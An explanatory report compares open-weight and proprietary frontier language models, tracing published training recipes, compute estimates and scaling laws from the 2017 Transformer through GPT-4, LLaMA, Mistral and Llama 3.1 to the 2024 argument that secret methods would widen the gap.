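# Open-weight and proprietary frontier AI models: published training methods, closed recipes and the gap between them

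## Open weights, closed models and training recipes

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of examples to process and produce text. A few companies build the most capable ones, and they differ in how much they disclose. Some let anyone download the trained model and describe how they made it. Others sell access through an app or a programming interface and publish little about their methods. This report is about whether other developers can still keep up if the best laboratories stop saying how they build their models.

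Developers often release a finished model without explaining how they made it. A rival company then gains the model but must still work out for itself how to make one.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, and in this report the term means the same as weights. A model with 8 billion parameters is, in practice, a file of 8 billion numbers and a program that combines them with the input. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

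The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Language models are mostly trained to predict the next token. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad information but no particular use.

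Post-training turns the base model into one people want to use. Developers may fine-tune it on selected examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better answers. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger pre-training runs, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training is therefore a growing part of what a company has to learn to catch up.

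A training recipe is everything a developer would need to repeat a training run apart from the hardware: the architecture (the layout of the network), the preparation of the data, the settings of the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the order of the stages and the design of the rewards. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished part of the recipe that improves performance. A downloadable model always comes with its architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. The rest of the recipe stays private unless the developer publishes it.

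### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training there is a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

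*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a model that is small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion tokens for smaller models of the same family. With that figure, the rule gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give a result more than ten times as large.

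The compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately because the model generates the answers it learns from. In the set-up of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the model generates an answer in one forward pass, a reference copy of the model evaluates it in another, and an ordinary training step follows. Using the operation counts above, the total is 2 + 2 + 6, or about ten operations per parameter for each generated token.

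Outsiders mostly have to guess a closed model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train but labels the figure speculative, whereas it labels its estimate for the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 confident. Any claim about how much of a closed model's lead comes from computing power is therefore uncertain too.

Two companies can use the same number of operations and train models of different quality, because one has the better recipe. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formalizes this multiplier as the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some level of performance with C operations and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). When the gain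 is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method matches a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

The multiplier is written as a function of C because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. A follower with few chips may therefore gain less from a leader's method than the leader does, even if it copies the method perfectly. If the follower has only enough compute to test the method on small models, it may also fail to notice how good the method is.

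*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes better methods as either reducing the compute needed for a given capability or increasing the capability gained from a given amount of compute. The first view is the natural one for a company that is short of chips. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides an example of such savings. It describes a model from the American research institute Ai2 that came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of similar size after training on roughly a sixth of the tokens, and so with roughly a sixth of the pre-training compute. That does not make the recipe six times as efficient, because Olmo 3 did not quite match Qwen 3 and the comparison is its developers' own. But it does show that a count of operations alone can be a poor guide to a model's capability.

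*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that effective compute in pre-training was growing more than tenfold a year, while physical compute was growing four- to fivefold. This implies that better methods were at least doubling effective compute each year. On those figures, a company with as many chips as the leader but a recipe two years out of date would have at most a quarter of the leader's effective compute. The estimate is rough and leaves out post-training, but it suggests how far rivals could fall behind when a laboratory stops publishing, unless they find the improvements themselves or buy enough chips to compensate.

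### What each degree of openness gives a competitor

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer publishes the training data and code. A closed, or proprietary, model is one that people can use only through its developer's products or interface, or not at all.

Many people call downloadable models "open source", but in software that term implies that others receive everything they need to rebuild the program. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, which most "open" releases omit. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, has written one for AI that requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not the data themselves. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this concession remains contested.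 Few developers meet even this weaker standard, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases met the definition's data requirement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, some of which differ only in licence terms. Four levels are enough to discuss who can keep up.

| What the developer releases | What a competitor can do with it | What the competitor still lacks | Example |
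|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Query the model, test it, collect its answers | The model and its recipe | Claude |
| Weights | Run, adapt and distil the model on its own machines | Training data, training code, most of the recipe | Llama 4 |
| Weights and a technical report | Also try the published methods in a model of its own | The data, and whatever the report omits | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Repeat the training run, change parts of it, build a successor | The hardware | Olmo 3 |

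Users of a chat interface can't see everything that produces its answers. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the product behind a chat window may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and several models at once. They focus on scientists who experiment on such products, but competitors face the same difficulty. If a rival's new product does better at arithmetic, the cause may be a better model or a calculator connected to it.

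A closed model's answers are valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It can be done either through an interface or with downloaded weights. With the weights, the student's developer can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, and nobody can cut off the developer's access. Distillation cannot directly make the student better than the best existing teacher, so a company that relies on it alone will stay behind the developers of the best models.

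Anyone who has a model's weights can keep a fixed version indefinitely, study its inner workings and fine-tune it for a rare language or for legal drafting. A company that could never have afforded the pre-training run can start from its result. However, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an earlier model in the Olmo series, calls open weights "only the *final* artifacts" of a recipe, and a competitor cannot learn from them alone how to train the next model.

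Weights let a competitor run, adapt and distil a model, while a recipe lets it build the next one. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an organisation that builds on other people's models can keep training the model it has but cannot rebuild it with a different data mixture, pre-training objective or architecture, because these changes require materials from earlier in the process. If the supplier stops releasing new versions or changes the licence, the organisation reaches a "dead end" that takes substantial effort to escape. *Project Greenhouse* argues for fully open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is hard to dispute.

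Technical reports vary greatly in how much of the training recipe they disclose. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), these reports and the shorter fact sheets known as model cards are typically insufficient to replicate the models they describe. But a competitor needs only the few ideas that account for most of the gain, and it can work out the rest by experiment if it has the staff and the chips. A report that lists benchmark scores and the size of the network is of little use to a rival, but one that names the idea that worked may be more useful than the weights, because it can save a year of trying ideas that don't work.

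A full release lets outsiders repeat a training run, alter one ingredient and see what changes. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the first model in its series, published the training code, the text corpus, the complete measurements from the run and more than 500 intermediate versions of the weights, saved every 1,000 steps. It also supplied tools to reconstruct which data the model saw at each point in training. However, the developers who disclose this much do not build the strongest models. *Olmo 3* describes its model as the strongest fully open reasoning model, but compares it with open-weight models of around 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest ones.

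### Three comparisons that people confuse

Discussions of who can keep up tend to conflate three comparisons. Comparing open and closed models is about products, specifically what people can download. Comparing leading and following companies is about their abilities, regardless of what they release, and the question about secret methods belongs here. Comparing American and Chinese companies also involves chip supply and export law.

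At present, most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading companies are American and mostly keep their best models closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, names Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes open release as the one big thing that most Chinese AI companies do differently from American ones.

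In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models as the starting point of a forecast for Chinese models, on the grounds that many Chinese models are open-weight. This works as a rough guide, but it fails wherever a company departs from the usual pattern, as several already have.

Developers behind the frontier sometimes keep their models closed too. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba releases the weights of many other models. There is a commercial reason to expect more closed models. 80,000 Hours notes that it is very hard to make money from free models, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some American models have open weights, and Raschka singles out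 Amazon's Ergo as the strongest of these.

Leading developers also publish, but selectively. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the open model used about a thirteenth as much compute as GPT-5. Because one company made both models, the difference between them reflects a decision about what to give away, not a difference in know-how. A leading developer could also publish a method and keep the model that uses it closed, and its rivals would still learn from the method.

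If Moonshot kept its next model closed, open-weight models might fall further behind closed ones even though no Chinese company had lost ground. They would also fall further behind if export controls slowed Chinese laboratories, even if secrecy about methods played no part. An observer who compared only open and closed models could not tell these two cases from each other, or from one in which a secret recipe had left everyone else behind.

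The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. Either can grow while the other shrinks, because the same lag corresponds to a larger difference in score when frontier models improve faster.

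Researchers estimate both from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and they measure against the frontier, the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date. This definition excludes private models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with such models, and Epoch AI adds that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The gap between two laboratories can therefore be larger than their released models suggest.

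## 2017–2024: published methods, the end of publication and the first newcomers

From 2017 to early 2022, the companies with the largest language models published much of how they had made them, though they kept many of the models closed. An engineer at a new company could put together most of a training recipe from about half a dozen papers. OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when it launched GPT-4 and declined to describe how it had built the model. By then the older papers had spread, and within sixteen months several newcomers had models that matched the original GPT-4 on some tests.

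### What an outsider could learn by early 2022

The network design came from research on translation. Most translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which work through a sentence one word at a time. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so extra processors are of little help. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. Their design, the Transformer, relates every token in a text to the others in a single calculation called attention. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It scores the token's query against the keys of all the tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions:

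Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of the whole text, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The calculation is mostly multiplying tables, so a graphics chip can do it for all tokens at once. The square root is also useful, because without it the scores grow large when keys are long, and the signal that training depends on almost vanishes.

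The paper also listed the number of layers, the optimiser settings, the formula for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the public datasets. Training the larger of the two main models took 3.5 days on eight chips, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a university group with one good server could check the result.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule, let developers estimate how much a bigger training budget would improve a model. The paper reported that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as training grows. On its figures, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. This gave newcomers a curve to show to investors. The paper also found that, with the number of parameters fixed, the ratio of width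 to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, which spared newcomers many experiments on the shape of the network.

OpenAI acted on the curve with GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the layers, width, batch size and learning rate for eight models, from one with 125 million parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 96 layers. It also describes how the team reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 570 gigabytes of usable text. They kept pages that resembled high-quality reference text, removed near-duplicates and added better sources.

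OpenAI also published the mixture of GPT-3's training data. Filtered web pages made up about four fifths of the available tokens but only 60% of those used in training, because OpenAI drew more heavily on sources it considered better. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the web text. OpenAI did not release the text itself and identified two of the five sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", so a competitor could build a similar dataset but not the same one.

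Google researchers published the mixture-of-experts design in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which described a layer with up to thousands of small "expert" networks and a gating network that selects a few of them for each input. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus and Zoph simplified the selection and reported pre-training up to seven times faster with the same computational resources. They also released their code and trained weights.

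In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* made post-training public by describing how OpenAI had made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that people had written to sample prompts. People then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

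Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. This was very good news for companies with few chips, but they still had to pay for their own human judgements, which determine much of the result.

Papers left out some of what building a large language model required. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that one participant compared such projects to experiments at a particle accelerator. Separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms and keep probing the model for problems. A newcomer could read about the results but had to hire people who knew how to do this work together.

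### Chinchilla and the price of a wrong rule

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended spending most extra compute on model size, advice that turned out to be wrong. It said that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI and other developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, although the largest was three times the size of the smallest.

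Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The paper's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

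These constants contained an error, which outside researchers found without access to DeepMind's data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot from the image file of a chart in DeepMind's paper. The published constants did not fit these runs. Part of the mismatch came from rounding, and the rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, in line with the DeepMind paper's other two methods and the model DeepMind built.

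The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give the following comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test its conclusion.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
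| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The part of Chinchilla's loss due to network size is slightly higher, and the part due to limited training text is much lower. The total loss differs only slightly because most of it is the 1.82 that no model can get below. The part that training can reduce fell by about 14%.

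A compute budget is best split between parameters and tokens when adding 1% to either would lower the loss by the same amount. In the formula, that happens when α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty. Both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so another 1% of text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as another 1% of parameters. With the corrected constants, the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter at budgets of this size. Parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text.

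On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size and correspondingly cheaper to run. By a rough estimate from the formula, a developer that kept to 300 billion tokens and only enlarged the network would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, and nearly seven times its compute. This estimate is an extrapolation and very sensitive to the formula's constants; the published ones would make it far larger. It is still a good example of effective compute, because for a developer following the old advice, adopting the published rule had the same effect as using several times as many chips.

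The earlier team had gone wrong partly because of its learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over a run. It used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A model measured midway through a run looks worse than one whose run was planned to end there, so training on less text seemed less effective than it was. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later studies also examined how the earlier team left some parameters out of its count. The paper varied the assumptions behind Chinchilla and found its guidance robust.

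*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores what the model will cost to run afterwards. A developer that expects millions of users may do better with a smaller model trained for much longer. Meta's researchers reached that conclusion in their first big release.

### What OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is about a hundred pages long, most of them on test results and safety. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer that OpenAI pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI stated that it was withholding the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. These make up nearly all of the recipe that OpenAI had published in the GPT-3 paper.

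OpenAI cited competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge the day after the launch. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He conceded that safety was not yet as pressing a reason as competition, but he expected that to change because models would eventually be powerful enough to do great harm in the wrong hands. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

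Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons matters. Competition explains why a company would hide its training method from rivals. Safety could also justify hiding the method if it would let reckless people build a dangerous model, but it is a weaker reason for withholding details such as the model's parameter count when OpenAI was selling access to the model itself.

Researchers objected on several grounds. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic argued that outsiders cannot judge where a model is safe to use, or anticipate its biases, without knowing what it was trained on. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, which makes tools for training models, accepted that a company may keep secrets but complained that OpenAI had presented a product announcement as research. He feared that other companies would do the same. In the same month, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives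 in Cyber-Defense* (2023) said that the report lacked almost all the details needed to understand the architecture.

Although some remember the report as a retreat from openness, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with setting a precedent for discussing a model's strengths, risks and limitations together. Such a discussion is more useful to the model's users than to competing developers.

Rivals did learn from the report that a large model's performance could be predicted from much smaller ones. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI gave the form of the curves but not the settings that made small runs such reliable guides to a large one. Knowing that such predictions were possible was still useful to a company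 about to spend a year's budget on a single run.

The lack of published information about GPT-4 makes its training compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and it warns that it had much less information than for most models. For GPT-3, anyone can calculate the figure, 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, from two published numbers.

### LLaMA and the "no moat" memo

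Three weeks before GPT-4 appeared, Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's paper, *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models*, shows how much a capable team could achieve with published methods. Meta used a Transformer with three refinements, and credited one each to GPT-3, Google's PaLM and GPT-Neo, a model from a volunteer research group. All of the training text came from public sources. The largest model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It nearly matched Chinchilla in size, data and compute, and Meta reported that it performed about as well.

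Meta departed from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter with its small models. It trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, or more than 140 per parameter, and the model was still improving when training ended. This is wasteful if only training costs count, but it produces a model that is cheap to run. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in Meta's paper with less than a tenth as many parameters.

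In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI listed LLaMA as the best outside language model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage. LLaMA scored 84.2%, close to the 85.5% scored by GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4, which was about to replace GPT-3.5, scored 95.3%.

Meta offered the weights to researchers on request, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download, and hobbyists and students began to fine-tune them. In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", an internal document by a Google researcher alarmed by this. "Moat" is investors' slang for an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The document expressed the researcher's opinion, not Google's policy.

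The author's evidence was mostly a timeline of the ten weeks since LLaMA's release. People had run the model on a phone and a laptop. A Stanford group had turned it into an instruction-following assistant, Alpaca, for a few hundred dollars. Others were using low-rank adaptation, a published technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so that fine-tuning can be done on a single graphics card. The author contrasted volunteers working with $100 and 13 billion parameters with Google's struggles with $10 million and 540 billion. The author argued that Google should stop guarding its methods and work with the open community, because improvements to small models were cheap and accumulated quickly.

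It was right that fine-tuning had become cheap, but the $100 covered only the last step, fine-tuning a model whose weights Meta had already trained. Meta's paper reports that training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took 135,168 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Renting those chips would have cost an outsider well over $100,000, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

The memo's comparison with ChatGPT was even weaker. It relied on figures for Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that university researchers had fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers claimed that Vicuna achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's marking of answers to 80 questions, but they called the evaluation non-scientific. A marker may miss errors in a fluent, well-organised answer.

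Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this suspicion within weeks in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style, but they did little or no better than the base model on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills that the copied answers did not cover. A stronger base model helped much more than additional imitation data, so the advantage that the memo had dismissed lay in pre-training.

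The memo also compared small models with the wrong rival. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when it launched, and GPT-4 had been out for seven weeks when SemiAnalysis published the memo, so even a small model that equalled ChatGPT would have been a generation behind. OpenAI reported MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%.

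The memo was right, however, that open models were gaining on proprietary ones. According to *Open and Closed* (2026), a survey of benchmark scores by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, Meta's Llama models took 13 months to match GPT-4 on HumanEval and on a mathematics test. Meta did that by training much larger models from scratch on much more text, the expensive work that the memo had suggested might become unnecessary.

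### Mistral and xAI

Mistral, a French company founded in the spring of 2023, is a better test of whether a small firm could use the published methods. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights that September and reported that it beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in its comparison. The accompanying paper cited other people's publications for the two main changes to the network and did not describe the training data. In December the company released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token. Epoch AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing yields 25%. Mixtral scored 29%, an early-2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 30% and Llama 2's largest model scored 25%. With margins of error of up to three points, these results barely separate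 the models, but Mixtral clearly performed at a similar level with far fewer active parameters than Llama 2's 70 billion.

Mistral then closed its best model, Mistral Large, which it released in February 2024 only through an interface. Epoch AI measured the model's score on GPQA Diamond at 34%, against 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the training compute from a press report that Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. At an assumed €1.90 per hour for an H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, and 30% use of the chip's capacity, €20 million buys about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. Both compute estimates are rough, and one benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equal. But Mistral, less than a year old and with a budget far below OpenAI's, had come close to GPT-4 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing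 about that model.

Elon Musk's company xAI took a similar route, but faster. It announced itself in July 2023 and presented a closed model, Grok-1, in November. According to xAI, Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU and 63.2% on HumanEval, above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 on both tests. Its overall design, which became public when xAI released the weights in March 2024, was familiar from the literature. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts Transformer with 314 billion parameters that uses two of its eight experts for each token.

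These cases show that published methods helped closed developers as much as open ones, since a company can use the findings in the Chinchilla paper without publishing its own. They do not show that papers alone were enough. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, was a joint first author of the Chinchilla paper, and his two co-founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. xAI recruited from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. These people brought experience that their papers do not contain, including knowledge of what had failed. It is hard to say how much of Mistral's speed came from published research and how much from its founders' experience of doing that research.

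### Llama 3.1: a recipe on the scale of GPT-4

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, and a long paper about it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 H100 chips. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly fifty times as much as the largest Llama 2 and more than a million times as much as the translation model of 2017. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI recorded 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 56% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This put a newcomer with open weights within a few points of the best closed models on this test, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

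The paper makes it possible to separate what Meta could borrow from what it had to find out.

| Part of the recipe | Published starting point | What Meta had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The Transformer and later published refinements | The exact dimensions, with 126 layers |
| Size and amount of text | The method of the Chinchilla paper | The right balance for its own data |
| Data preparation | Filtering and removal of duplicates, as for GPT-3 | New quality filters and a mixture of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages |
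| Post-training | Human rankings and a reward model, as for InstructGPT | Six rounds of collecting answers and retraining |
| Use of hardware | Known ways of dividing a network among chips | Keeping 16,000 chips at work on one run |

Meta's choice of model size shows how a published method can be more useful than a published answer. At Meta's budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given roughly 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta instead repeated the experiment on its own data, training models of up to 16 billion parameters with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and extrapolated to the full run. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The best ratio depends on the text, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had also found in a study that Besiroglu and colleagues cite. With Meta's data, a follower that copied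 the number 20 would have built too large a model, but it would have found the right size by copying the procedure, if it could afford the small runs.

Published papers had helped Meta least with hardware. Over one 54-day period, the training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta traced roughly three quarters of these failures to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Its engineers had to write tools to find a faulty chip among thousands and restart quickly, but they still kept the system training more than 90% of the time. Few organisations had ever had enough chips to need to learn how to do this.

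Meta deliberately kept the rest simple. It chose a dense network, in which every parameter works on every token, over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. Hoffmann and colleagues had also given a reason for caution, noting that the savings from routing tokens to experts seemed to diminish in very large models. For the final stage of post-training, Meta used direct preference optimisation instead of the reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT. This method, developed by Stanford researchers, adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta found that it needed less compute and was easier to scale.

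These choices required extra compute, which Meta had. On Epoch AI's central estimate, Llama 3.1 405B used almost twice as much as GPT-4 and came out sixteen months later. Meta's success therefore does not prove that its recipe was as good as OpenAI's, because a company with plenty of chips can make up for a less efficient method. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture of experts trained with less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. By then anyone, including DeepSeek, could read Meta's account of how to train a model of GPT-4's class, although Meta later turned to closed models itself.

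## 2024: the argument that secret methods would widen the gap

In June 2024, several newcomers had models nearly as good as GPT-4, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that they would soon fall behind. He made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to build AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His main concern was national security, and he wanted American laboratories to guard their methods against Chinese spies. But his argument rests on a general claim about competition, that followers had kept up because the leaders had shared their methods.

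### The argument

Aschenbrenner wrote that until "a couple years ago", or about 2022, everything was published, from the basic method of training a large Transformer on internet text to refinements such as the Chinchilla rule and the mixture of experts. Companies were therefore using much the same recipe, and the quality of their models depended mostly on how much money they had raised and how many chips they had bought. He thought this was also why open models were "pretty good".

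By 2024, he continued, the leading laboratories were making nearly all the progress on the best models and had stopped publishing it. He called academic research "surprisingly irrelevant". A follower could still read the old papers, but they would become less useful every year.

He also thought the old recipe was about to stop working, because developers were running out of text. In the first essay of the series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl contains over 100 trillion, but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Developers can train on the same text several times, but he cited research in which the benefit quickly disappeared after 16 passes. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers double the amount of text when they quadruple the compute. Training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year, so a developer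 following the rule would have gone from 15 trillion tokens to 30 trillion in little more than a year.

Aschenbrenner called this limit the data wall. He expected laboratories to get past it with AI-written training data, reinforcement learning and models that learn by practising. His example was AlphaGo, the Go program that imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He thought a laboratory that found the equivalent for language models would keep it secret, and laboratories without it would be stuck however many chips they bought. He conceded a "very real chance" that everyone would get stuck. Training data was less limited than his figures suggest, since Alibaba trained some of its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

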